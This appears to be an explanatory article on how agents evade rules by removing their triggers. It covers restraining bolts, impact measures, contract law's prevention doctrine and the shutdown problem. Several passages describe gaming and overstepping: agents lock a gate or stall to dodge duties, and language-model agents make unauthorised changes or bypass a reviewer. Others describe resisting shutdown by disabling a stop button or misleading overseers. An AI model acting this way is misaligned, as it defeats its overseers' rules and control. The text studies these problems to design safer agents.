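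These demonstrations all use one small game, with penalties that the designers chose by trial and error. The way the bolt handles exceptions could also let an agent avoid a norm. It implements an exception as a reward that cancels the penalty. For instance, taking wood incurs a penalty of 100, but a merchant who has no wood also receives a reward of 100. A merchant who has wood could dump it to regain the exception, then take more. The game happens to discourage this by penalising merchants who unload goods away from the market.

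### Does penalising violations prevent luring?

Penalising violations does prevent luring. For the crossing rule, a normative restraining bolt amounts to the penalty P discussed above. If the robot never overlooks anyone, luring earns 89 at any value of P, which is 6 less than yielding. The robot would lure people only if it received a bonus for each actual wait. A bonus for each trip on which the conditional rule holds would encourage extra trips but not luring, because the robot would receive the same bonus when the crossing was empty.

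A normative restraining bolt does nothing about the lock, however, which the robot still chooses at any penalty above 0.4.

### Calculating the penalties

AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) lists three weaknesses of the 2024 method: designers must tune the penalties by hand, the agent must learn again when a norm changes, and the best policy is not guaranteed to minimise violations. In response, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in their paper of the same title, developed ordered normative restraining bolts, which treat each norm as a separate objective and calculate the penalties needed to enforce a given order of priority, with the agent's own task last.

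The calculation first finds every policy that is optimal for some combination of penalties. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the smallest penalties that produce the required order. This gives the designer a principled way to choose penalties, but finding them for two norms took up to 256 gigabytes of memory, even in a fairly small environment.

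In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) combine the bolts with neural networks to handle larger environments, and search for good penalties by trial. They trained Pac-Man agents with two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO. For each setting, they evaluated 20 separately trained policies over 10,000 games each. The table gives the average number of violations per game.

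| Rule | Algorithm | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat no ghosts | DQN | 3.71 | 0.0089 |
| Eat no ghosts | PPO | 3.64 | 0.0048 |
| Eat a ghost before reaching 100 points | DQN | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Eat a ghost before reaching 100 points | PPO | 0.73 | 0.056 |

This is strong evidence that penalties can suppress violations in a complex game, but raising them eventually stops helping. As the penalty for eating ghosts rose, violations and the score both fell, then levelled off. The search settled on a penalty of 1,637, and larger penalties had little further effect.

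The counts do not show how Pac-Man avoided eating ghosts. It could have steered around edible ghosts or left the power pellets alone, so that the ghosts never became edible. The 2022 experiments imposed the second approach by forbidding Pac-Man to eat power pellets. This removed the trigger for the ban on eating ghosts, and Pac-Man ate none in 1,000 games. The only harm was to its own win rate, which was 13.9%, compared with 90.7% under the simple ban on eating ghosts.

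### A deadline that did not arrive

In the 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues gave Pac-Man two conflicting rules: eat no ghosts, and eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. The second rule had priority. Trained with PPO, Pac-Man broke the second rule in 3.6% of games and ate about one ghost per game, which is a sensible compromise.

With DQN, Pac-Man broke the second rule in 40.6% of games but ate only 0.09 ghosts per game. So in about half of all games, it neither ate a ghost nor violated its duty to eat one, which is possible only if its score never reached the deadline of 100. We can't tell from the averages whether Pac-Man was stalling or the ghosts caught it early. It won only 18% of games, so this was hardly a successful strategy, but in a count of violations, the games in which the deadline never arrived still pass as compliance with the second rule.

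### Why a better search does not find yielding

The 2026 paper also gives a reason to avoid strict priorities. If a self-driving car's first priority is to avoid collisions, it should never leave the garage, because every journey carries some risk. Staying there removes the occasions for a collision, but the car's owner cannot go anywhere. Neufeld and colleagues instead score policies by a weighted sum of reward and compliance with each norm. Slightly more violations of an important norm are then acceptable if they bring a large improvement elsewhere.

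In one Pac-Man test, weighting the most important norm more heavily reduced violations of it only slightly, while violations of a less important norm rose sharply. A moderate weighting gave better results overall. Moderate weighting could also stop the robot that overlooks one pedestrian in 1,000 from giving up 90 points for a lock.

A larger penalty would not make the robot yield when locking the gate subtracts only 2. Neufeld and colleagues note that every policy a normative restraining bolt can teach is optimal for some combination of penalties. At the crossing, driving through is optimal for small penalties and locking the gate for large ones, but yielding is not optimal for any penalty. A search over penalties for that one rule would therefore never find yielding, even if the designer's scoring system ranked it first. To make yielding optimal, the designer would need to penalise each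 violation of the original rule by more than 1 and add norms that penalise locking the gate by more than 3 and sounding the horn by more than 2.

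## Do impact measures prevent trigger removal?

An impact measure is a penalty on how much an agent changes the world, or what can be achieved in it, compared with a baseline such as what would have happened had the agent done nothing. Designers use such measures to avoid listing every harmful change in advance. At the crossing, the penalty must exceed 3 for locking the gate and 2 for sounding the horn, and be close to zero for yielding. The best-known measures can meet these requirements if the robot welds the gate shut. They do much worse if the robot locks the gate and keeps the key, because they measure what the robot itself can still do, and a robot with a key can do almost everything it could before.

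The thresholds of 3 and 2 hold only if the robot never overlooks anyone. If it overlooks one pedestrian in 1,000 and loses 10,000 points per violation, yielding earns only 45 points, so the impact penalty must exceed 53 for the lock and 42 for the horn. A designer who raises the penalty for violations must therefore raise the impact penalty too.

However, a penalty is more flexible than a ban. If the robot's brakes have failed and each violation subtracts 10, leaving the gate open earns about 50. Locking it earns 98 minus the impact penalty, so the robot locks the gate unless that penalty exceeds about 48.

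### Three ways to measure a change

Many impact measures subtract a term from the reward for the task:

r − β × d(s, s′).

Here r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β is the weight of the penalty.

An obvious choice for d is how hard it would be to return from s to s′. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that this treats all irreversible changes alike. An agent that has broken one vase can never return to the baseline, so it loses nothing more by breaking another 99. Their alternative, relative reachability, considers every state instead of one. Let N be the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y if it does its best, and let γ be a number just below 1. The reachability of y from x is

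R(x, y) = E[γ^N],

where E means the average over chance events. It is 1 if the agent is already at y, slightly lower if y is a few steps away, and 0 if the agent can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability:

d(s, s′) = average over all states y of max(R(s′, y) − R(s, y), 0).

Breaking 100 vases now gets a larger penalty than breaking one because it puts more states out of reach. Gains in reachability count as zero.

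Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. Q_i(s, a) is the total that the agent could collect from auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that reward. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

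The idea is that an agent that can still pursue many arbitrary goals can probably still pursue the one its designers should have given it. This penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because disabling its own off-switch makes an agent better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not deter that.

The future-task approach, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, rewards the agent for remaining able to do another task after the present one. Each possible future task consists of reaching one particular state. If the agent needs N steps to reach it from where it is, and would have needed N′ steps from the baseline state, it receives a bonus of

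β × γ^max(N, N′),

averaged over the possible tasks. The maximum ensures that the agent gains nothing by doing better than the baseline. The agent receives the whole bonus when the present task ends, but only a fraction 1 − γ of it at each earlier step. In a world without chance events, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

### Compared with what?

The simplest baseline for an impact measure is the starting state. This works if only the agent changes anything, but otherwise the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one test, set in a sushi restaurant, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer, who will eat it. Eating is irreversible, so an agent penalised for departures from the starting state takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

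At the crossing, this baseline can even reward trigger removal. Suppose someone switches the robot on at dawn, before the city unlocks the gate. Once the gate is open, the state differs from the starting state, and the robot can reduce its penalty by locking the gate again.

The inaction baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since the start. Under this baseline, the agent is not penalized for the customer's meal, but a problem called offsetting arises. In another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would have smashed it. The vase would be broken if the agent had done nothing, so the penalty continues as long as the vase is intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a robot that earned a reward for repairing a jammed gate would have a reason to jam it again.

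Stepwise inaction compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent incurs the penalty for rescuing the vase only once, so it has no reason to undo the rescue. But if it puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it. To catch such delayed effects, designers use a model of the environment to compare what would happen if the agent acted and then did nothing with what would happen if it did nothing from that step on.

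Even with these predictions, stepwise inaction can remove the incentive to repair damage. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open a door to leave for the shops, and the wind will then knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. Leaving the door open then counts as doing nothing, so the agent has no incentive to close it. A robot that had to shut the gate briefly to turn its cart around would likewise have no reason to reopen it.

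They therefore recommend the baseline of inaction from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. To stop it from undoing good results, they suggest giving the task reward in every state where the result still holds, such as every state with an intact vase. The drawback is that the designer must specify which effects belong to the task.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where the car would crash if the agent did nothing. Stepwise inaction then puts no penalty on spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but such a default is hard to define without knowing the task.

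### Small grids and SafeLife

The early tests took place in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves between squares. Turner and colleagues used five, each designed to reveal a different fault. The table shows which versions behaved correctly. The first version uses stepwise inaction, and relative reachability uses inaction from the start.

| Version | Keeps a crate out of a corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves its off-switch alone | Doesn't undo a rescue | Doesn't block a pallet |
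|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Same, inaction from the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same, penalising only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

All these agents except the last planned ahead with a perfect model of the game. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test. In the crate test, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the side effect, which supports the idea that many goals depend on the same abilities. But the agent never reached its goal when λ was above 1.

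The future-task approach also did well in small worlds. In a game with two boxes and two coins, the agent with no penalty caused two side effects per game, and the agent with an exact future-task bonus caused none. With three boxes and three coins, the exact calculation ran out of memory, but an agent that used a neural network to estimate the bonus caused 1.04 side effects per game instead of 3. In the sushi restaurant, the agent using the network interfered in 64% of games when it had no baseline and 5% when it had one.

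*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent builds or removes patterns of cells and should leave the green ones undisturbed, although disturbing them doesn't affect its reward. According to the paper, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before they could handle such large, changing worlds.

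*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks, using only one auxiliary reward. It compared the method with PPO, the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher than PPO's |
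| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower than PPO's |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar to PPO's |

This was good evidence that such a penalty could work outside tiny grids, though the agents were tested on the levels they had trained on. A cruder penalty, on every cell that differed from its starting value, prevented more side effects in two of the tasks, but the agent earned less. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the crude penalty usually earned nothing. As Turner and colleagues increased λ, the weight of the penalty, their agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving.

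None of these tests included a rule whose trigger the agent could remove. They measured whether agents avoid breaking things, so we have to infer what the same penalties would do at the crossing.

### A lock and a weld

Suppose a world has three states: the gate is open with nobody on the crossing, open with someone on it, or shut. Each trip takes one step, as does unlocking the gate, and γ is 0.99. The baseline is an open gate with nobody on the crossing. From there, the reachability of an occupied crossing is 0.980, because someone usually comes within a trip or two. Reachability falls only to 0.970 if the robot locks the gate and keeps the key, but it falls to 0 if the robot welds the gate shut.

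The table gives the average loss over the three states and the weight β at which yielding becomes the better option. It assumes that welding subtracts 2, like locking, and that the impact penalty applies once. It leaves out the effects of the deliveries, which are the same in every row.

| What the robot does | Average loss of reachability | β must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Welds the gate shut | 0.660 | 4.5 |
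| Locks the gate and keeps the key | 0.0066 | 455 |
| Sounds the horn | 0.024 | 83 |
| Yields | 0 | — |

Deterring the robot from using a lock that can be reopened takes a weight 100 times as large as deterring it from welding, although both keep out the same five people. Such a large weight would also discourage deliveries, which are irreversible if the customer keeps the parcel. With the weight β at 455, any delivery that lowered the average reachability by more than 0.022 would subtract more than the 10 points it earned, so the robot would stay in its depot.

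If the baseline is inaction from the start, the penalty applies on every trip while the gate is locked, so about a tenth of the weight is enough. But some versions set γ to exactly 1, so they penalize only irreversible changes. In the 2018 tests, Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability with γ = 1 and this baseline was among the best combinations. At the crossing, this combination subtracts nothing for a lock with a key, because the gate can be unlocked, and nothing for the horn, because someone will still come eventually. If the state also included how frightened people were, and they stayed frightened, the horn's effect would count as irreversible.

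Attainable utility preservation has the same weakness. Turner and colleagues prove a limit on how much a reversible change can affect the agent's ability to pursue any goal that pays between 0 and 1 per step. If the agent can move between two states in at most k steps either way, the most it could earn from each differs by no more than

(1 − γ^k) ÷ (1 − γ).

For a gate that takes one step to lock or unlock, the difference is 1. For an irreversible change, it can approach 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 250 when γ is 0.996, the value used in the gridworlds. If each auxiliary reward could otherwise earn the full 250, locking the gate would subtract at most λ/250. For this to exceed 3, λ would have to be above 750. With λ at 750, any act that permanently removed a tenth of the robot's abilities would subtract 75 of the 100 points it can earn in a day.

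This leniency is deliberate. In SafeLife, it let the agent push crates aside and put them back later, which helped it earn more reward than the agent with the crude penalty. But unlocking a gate later doesn't undo the harm to people who missed appointments while it was locked. With stepwise inaction, the robot also incurs no further penalty for leaving the gate locked all day, but would be penalized for unlocking it.

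The future-task bonus depends mostly on the state when the task ends. If γ is 0.99, each earlier step counts for a hundredth as much. A robot could therefore lock the gate in the morning, make its ten deliveries, and unlock the gate before finishing. Every future task would then be as easy as if the robot had never touched the gate, but five people would not have crossed. The robot that welds the gate would still lose much of its bonus.

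Whether a change is reversible therefore depends on whose loss we consider. The robot can reopen the gate, but it can't undo a pedestrian's missed train. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) make a similar distinction for language-model agents in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*. They classify sending an email as irreversible because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message. By that standard, turning someone away at a gate is irreversible too.

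### Counting what other people can do

An impact measure can penalize locking a gate and keeping the key if it counts the effect on the people outside. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) adds other agents' expected future rewards, multiplied by a "caring coefficient", to the acting agent's own. In one experiment, two agents in a small world must each enter a factory to make a box, and there is only one key. The first agent can leave with the key, so that the second never gets in. This is close to locking a gate and keeping the key. The table shows what the first agent learned to do when both acted at the same time.

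| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key subtracted 1 from the first agent's reward and added 90 to the second's, so even a very small weight on the second agent's reward changed the first agent's behaviour. Measures of the first agent's own abilities need not have this effect, because that agent still has the key.

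For the crossing, let v be how much one person values getting across, multiplied by the robot's caring coefficient. v works like the earlier bonus for each satisfied trip, so yielding is again best only if v is between 0.6 and 1.2. Above that range, the robot lures people to the crossing, provided they value getting across as much as those who come without being lured.

Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version without the upper limit, which lowers the agent's reward if others end up worse off than in the initial state but does not raise it if they end up better off. Luring would then earn no credit for the extra five people and would stay 6 points below yielding. Alamdari and colleagues note that the agent might still do some harm and then just enough good to offset it.

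Other versions differ in when they count people's losses. The basic version considers only what others can do after the agent has finished, so the robot could again lock the gate all day and unlock it in the evening. The version for agents that act at the same time prevents this, but it requires the designer to estimate people's rewards while the robot is working.

The basic version can also give an agent a reason never to finish, because the agent is penalized for harming others only at the end. The clerk who never closes the file avoids the rule in the same way. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will finish if it loses some reward at every step, later rewards count in full, and it is able to finish.

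Caring about others does not always prevent trigger removal. In another example from the same paper, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path runs through a garden that belongs to one of them. The owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. The acting agent takes the short path if it ignores the owner, and walks around the garden if it gives the owner a weight of 1. If the weight is 10, it gives up 50 points of its own to build a fence, which forces the third agent to walk around too. It does this because it would count one more person in the garden as a loss of 200 points. A robot that gave great weight to pedestrians' safety and little to their journeys would lock the gate for the same reason.

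An impact measure could instead count what people are able to do. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes a bonus for leaving the world so that others can start the activities they may want to pursue. If one of these is walking to the other side, the robot loses the bonus when it leaves the gate locked, and a footbridge preserves it. But people frightened by the horn can still start walking, so the robot keeps the bonus when it sounds the horn. A measure based on people's expected rewards does penalize the horn, because it counts the journeys they no longer make.

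All these versions need information about other people, and it isn't obvious where a robot would get it. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) proposes an agent that estimates how others fare by imagining itself in their place. This works only if the agent shares at least some of their goals. A delivery robot that imagined itself in a pedestrian's place at the gate might assign no value to crossing. Even with good estimates, the designer has to decide how many of the robot's points a pedestrian's journey is worth. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have solved neither problem.

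### What a baseline adds to deontic logic

A ranking of worlds could forbid the lock only after the designer had distinguished crossings that the robot emptied from crossings where nobody came. An inaction baseline can supply this distinction, because if someone would have crossed had the robot done nothing, the robot is the reason the crossing is empty.

For a single trip, this requires knowing whether someone would have come. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent in a room where there is a 10% chance that a person will enter and knock over a vase. The agent should not interfere if the person is about to do so, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90% of cases. A comparison with the average outcome cannot distinguish these cases. A simulator can replay the same chance events without the agent, but they see no clear way to do this elsewhere. The robot's designer can still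 estimate that a locked gate keeps out five people a day on average. That is enough to set a penalty, but not to tell whether the lock kept anyone out on the third trip.

A baseline does not show which rule an act evaded, or whether it evaded any. A landowner who fells his pines early to keep woodpeckers away changes the land in the same way as one who fells them early to pay a debt, so both incur the same penalty, even if no woodpecker lives within 100 miles of the second. A hospital that clearly evades a rule by keeping patients waiting in ambulances would incur little penalty, because the change is small and the hospital soon reverses it.

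The penalty also applies to changes that people want. A footbridge alters the crossing far more than a lock does, and a fire authority that prevents a fire changes the course of events. Measures that count only losses penalize such changes less. Krakovna and colleagues note that counting gains as well can hinder desirable changes. A designer can exempt the footbridge by name, but impact measures were supposed to make listing such cases unnecessary.

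### Penalties for language-model agents

Side effects remain common in current agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 office tasks and found that they made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. The rate was still 12.8% in runs where the agent achieved its goal, so checking only the result would have missed those changes.

Language models have no list of states over which to average, and calculating what they could earn from many auxiliary rewards is impractical. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, therefore generalise attainable utility preservation to any set of scores. Their penalty for action a in state s is

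Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|,

where a₀ is a cautious default action and each q_i is an overseer's score. An overseer may be a smaller language model, a simple safety check, or anything else that produces a number. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of its own score minus λ times this penalty.

This removes the restriction to the robot's own abilities. Suppose one overseer predicts how many people will cross during the day, and the default is to leave the gate alone. The prediction is 5 for yielding, 0 for the lock, 1 for the horn and 10 for luring. The penalties are then 0, 5λ, 4λ and 5λ, so yielding beats all three whenever λ is above 0.6. Too high a caring coefficient makes the robot lure people, but no value of λ above 0.6 does. However, a footbridge that attracted five more people would incur the same penalty as the lock, and the designer has to think of counting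 pedestrians.

Other recent work penalises specific harms. *RLVP* (2026) rewards a language model for completing its task and subtracts points for forbidden steps, such as repeating a request that someone has just refused. On a difficult benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold. The model rarely completed those tasks with or without the penalty, so this result is weak evidence about whether the penalty reduces ability. On simpler tasks, the model's success rate stayed high with the penalty.

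*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested whether a penalty makes agents help each other more safely. Two agents worked on separate tasks in a shared codebase, and one needed a change to a file that only the other could edit. A reviewer was supposed to approve such changes but was unavailable, and the file's owner often made the change anyway, as a favour. In the tasks used for this comparison, the obvious change would break software belonging to an absent team, but a safe alternative always existed. Each condition covered 200 tasks.

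| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
| Penalty for harmful favours | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
| Feedback on which change had caused the harm | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, mostly because the agents chose safer changes, but also because they helped less often. An agent can avoid a penalty on harmful favours by doing no favours, much as the robot can avoid a penalty on collisions by keeping people off the crossing. Feedback reduced harm almost as much overall, and the agents helped more often.

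The decline in favours meant that fewer agents completed their tasks, but every favour also bypassed the reviewer, so whether the decline was a loss depends on what the designer wanted. In a separate test, Choudhury and colleagues instructed agents to edit only the files needed for their own tasks, which eliminated favours altogether. The owners of the files still completed all their own tasks, but the agents that needed changes to those files completed none of theirs.

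## Can the motive to remove the trigger be cancelled?

A designer can cancel the robot's motive for locking the gate by making it stop even for people it has shut out, or by rewarding it for each wait. Bans and impact penalties leave the motive in place and try to outweigh it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) criticise that approach when discussing agents that might deceive their programmers. If such an agent would gain from deception, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to search for ways of misleading people that the penalty's definition misses. They would rather build a system that never searches for such ways.

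### When a party prevents a condition

Contract law has rules for parties who remove triggers. A contract can make an obligation depend on an uncertain future event, called a condition. Suppose a company must license its software to a customer if an independent engineer approves it. The company regrets the bargain and bribes the engineer to refuse. Read literally, the contract then doesn't require the company to license the software.

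This example comes from UNIDROIT's *Chapter 5*, part of a set of model rules for international contracts. Under article 5.3.3, a party who breaches certain duties by preventing a condition from being fulfilled "may not rely on the non-fulfilment of the condition". The company must therefore license the software.

Several national laws have a similar rule. Under section 162 of the German Civil Code, translated in LawEuro's *Title 4. Conditions and specification of time*, if the party who would lose by a condition prevents it from being met in bad faith, "the condition is deemed to have been satisfied". Article 156 of the Swiss Code of Obligations, in Lawbrary's *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code*, applies the same rule to either party. American courts call their version the prevention doctrine. A New York court explained in *Thor Props., LLC v Chetrit Group LLC* that the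 doctrine derives from the duty of good faith implied in every contract, and applies only where it fits what the parties intended.

| Rule | Fault required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| German Civil Code, section 162(1) | Bad faith by the party who would lose by the condition | The condition counts as satisfied |
| Swiss Code of Obligations, article 156 | Bad faith by either party | The condition counts as satisfied |
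| UNIDROIT Principles, article 5.3.3 | Breach of the duty of good faith and fair dealing, or of co-operation | The party cannot rely on the condition's absence |
| Prevention doctrine (New York) | Causing or consenting to the condition's failure, where the doctrine fits the parties' intent | The party cannot rely on the condition's absence |

Article 5.3.3 also covers the reverse case, in which a party wrongfully brings a condition about. In one of UNIDROIT's examples, a manufacturer may drop its sales agent if sales fall short of a target. The manufacturer finds a cheaper agent, so it withholds supplies until the first agent misses the target. It cannot then treat the contract as over. The same reasoning would apply to a taxi that waits until evening to use an exception to the speed limit.

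These rules do not forbid every influence on a condition. Under UNIDROIT's commentary, article 5.3.3 does not oblige a party to make all reasonable efforts to bring a condition about, so a robot under such a rule would not have to lure anyone. If a condition depends entirely on one party's wishes, as when someone will sell "if I decide to", there may be no obligation. The article also excludes conditions that the law imposes, so it would not apply to the landowners who felled their pines before woodpeckers arrived. Courts do not always accept arguments based on the prevention doctrine either. New York Appellate Digest (2020) reports that an appeals court held that the doctrine did not help buyers who had defaulted on several linked contracts.

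### Stopping for people who are not there

The equivalent rule for the robot is to stop on every trip where a pedestrian would have been on the crossing if the robot had not interfered. Locking the gate then doesn't reduce the number of stops the robot must make. Suppose each missed stop subtracts P points, and the robot can tell which trips those are.

| What the robot does beforehand | Payoff if it makes every required stop | Payoff if it makes none |
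|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 | 100 − 5P |
| Locks the gate | 93 | 98 − 5P |
| Sounds the horn | 93 | 98 − 5P |
| Lures people | 94 | 99 − 5P |

In both columns, the robot does best by leaving pedestrians alone. The penalty only has to make stopping worthwhile, so yielding is the best option whenever P exceeds 1, however large P is. Under the original rule, no penalty made yielding the best option.

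A robot behind a locked gate may not know when someone would have come. If it knows only that the chance is 0.5, it can stop on every trip, which subtracts 10, or never stop, which subtracts 5P on average. When P exceeds 1, it loses more than 5 either way, so locking the gate is worth less than 93.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call a similar scheme a policy counterfactual. In their example, a robot hands out "over 18" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. It earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses one for serving anybody else. It also loses a point for each ID check and for each mistake a human inspector corrects, but inspectors check only 1% of guests. The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband, which earns 0.99 points per guest on average. Giving them only to people who look like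 adults would earn about 0.50.

Armstrong and O'Rourke correct this by making the reward for a drink depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. That depends only on whether the guest is an adult, which the robot cannot change. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes to be adults. Checking every ID would be a poor policy to follow, because each check subtracts a point, but it works as a standard of comparison.

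### What the rule gets wrong

In the software example, the customer still gets the licence, but at the crossing, stopping behind a locked gate does not help the people outside. The rule helps them only if it deters the robot from locking the gate.

The rule also treats shutting someone out as no better than running them over. Suppose the robot's brakes have failed. If it leaves the gate open, it hits five people on average and earns 100 − 5P. If it locks the gate, it hits nobody but is still penalized for five missed stops and earns 98 − 5P, so it leaves the gate open. The designer can correct this by adding a separate penalty of more than 0.4 for each person the robot hits. That penalty also protects people the robot has lured, for whom the new rule does not require it to stop. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that policy counterfactuals have a related limit, since people cannot use an event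 to control an agent that responds only to what would have happened.

A footbridge causes the opposite problem. If the robot builds one and everybody uses it, the crossing is empty, but the robot must still make five pointless stops a day because five people would have been there without the bridge. Contract law avoids such results by requiring fault. A designer could likewise exempt any act that leaves people able to get across, but would then have to decide which acts qualify. Using the horn arguably does.

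The designer also needs to know whether anyone would have come to the crossing if the robot had not interfered. If it didn't interfere, the designer can see who came. If it locked the gate, the designer must estimate the chance that someone would have come on each trip. The estimate can be rough if the penalty P is large. Suppose the robot loses e × P for each trip on which it doesn't stop, where e is the estimated chance. Locking is worse than yielding if 10 × e × P exceeds 3, so with a penalty of 10, any estimate above 0.03 is enough. But if the designer doesn't notice that the robot has put up a false "closed" sign, the empty crossing will look natural and the estimate will be zero.

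Random inspections can replace the estimate. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that if an agent gets the same constant reward whenever an event occurs, and can't influence the event's probability, it behaves as if the event were impossible. Suppose that on a random 1% of days, an inspector reopens the gate before the first trip, and only those days count towards the robot's score. Locking the gate then subtracts 2 and saves no waits, so locking is worth 93 and yielding is worth 95. The robot must not find out which days count, because on the other days it would have no reason to avoid hitting people. An inspector also can't undo the effect of the horn.

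### Paying for each wait

The other remedy leaves the rule as it is and pays the robot c points for each time it waits, much like the earlier bonus for each satisfied trip. The payoffs become:

- yields: 95 + 5c
- locks the gate: 98
- sounds the horn: 97 + c
- lures people: 89 + 10c

Yielding beats locking when 5c is more than 3, so c must exceed 0.6. This is also enough to deter the robot from using the horn, which requires only 0.5. Yielding beats luring when 5c is less than 6, so c must be below 1.2. The penalty for driving through must remain in force.

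The two limits lie on either side of 1, the number of points a wait subtracts. If the robot receives 1 point per wait, it neither gains nor loses from pedestrians, so it has no reason to give up points for a lock or music. The range exists only because interfering also subtracts points. If a lock subtracts L points and keeps out five people, the lower limit is 1 − L/5. If music subtracts M points and brings five more, the upper limit is 1 + M/5. With L and M both at 0.1, the range narrows to between 0.98 and 1.02. It also narrows if the effects last. A lock that subtracts 2 points but keeps people out for 100 days would prevent 500 waits, so the lower limit would be 0.996.

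Compensating the robot for waiting has some advantages over making it stop for absent people. Nobody has to estimate who would have come, and a robot with a footbridge makes no pointless stops. Compensation also removes the incentive to lock the gate after the first pedestrian has crossed, because the remaining waits are no longer worth avoiding.

However, the compensation must match the points lost by waiting. Suppose each wait subtracts 2 points instead of 1 during a busy week. Yielding is then best only if c is between 1.6 and 2.2. This range does not overlap with the ordinary one, so no fixed compensation works in both ordinary and busy weeks.

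### The shutdown button

The same two limits appear in work on building agents that people can switch off. An agent with a goal and a stop button will usually achieve more of its goal if nobody presses the button, so it has a reason to disable the button or mislead the people who might press it. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) describes the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

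The press is a trigger, and shutting down is the required response. Preventing the press is like locking the gate, and causing it is like luring people.

Soares and colleagues model an agent that acts, observes whether anyone has pressed the shutdown button, and then acts again. The agent maximises a utility function, which scores each outcome. The designers use one function, U_N, for normal operation and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down after a press. They must choose how highly to score a shutdown. Soares and colleagues prove that if the score is too low, the agent will accept a loss to make the press less likely, and if it is too high, the agent will accept a loss to make the press more likely.

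Their proof also gives the lower limit. Let V be the value of normal operation after the agent has interfered, and k the amount that interfering subtracts. Let m be the probability that nobody would have pressed the button anyway, and d the increase in that probability due to the interference. The agent interferes if a shutdown is worth less than

V − (m × k) ÷ d.

For a single trip at the crossing, the lock subtracts 0.2, so V is 9.8 and k is 0.2. The chance that nobody comes rises from 0.5 to 1, so m and d are both 0.5. The limit is therefore 9.6. A trip with a wait is worth 9 + c, so the robot locks the gate if c is below 0.6, as before. Soares and colleagues add that the less an agent loses by manipulating, the more exactly the value of a shutdown must be set.

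Goldstein and Robinson (2024) take the opposite approach in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposing agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown, but it may manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, for example by threatening harm. They argue that designers can overcome this problem.

### Utility indifference

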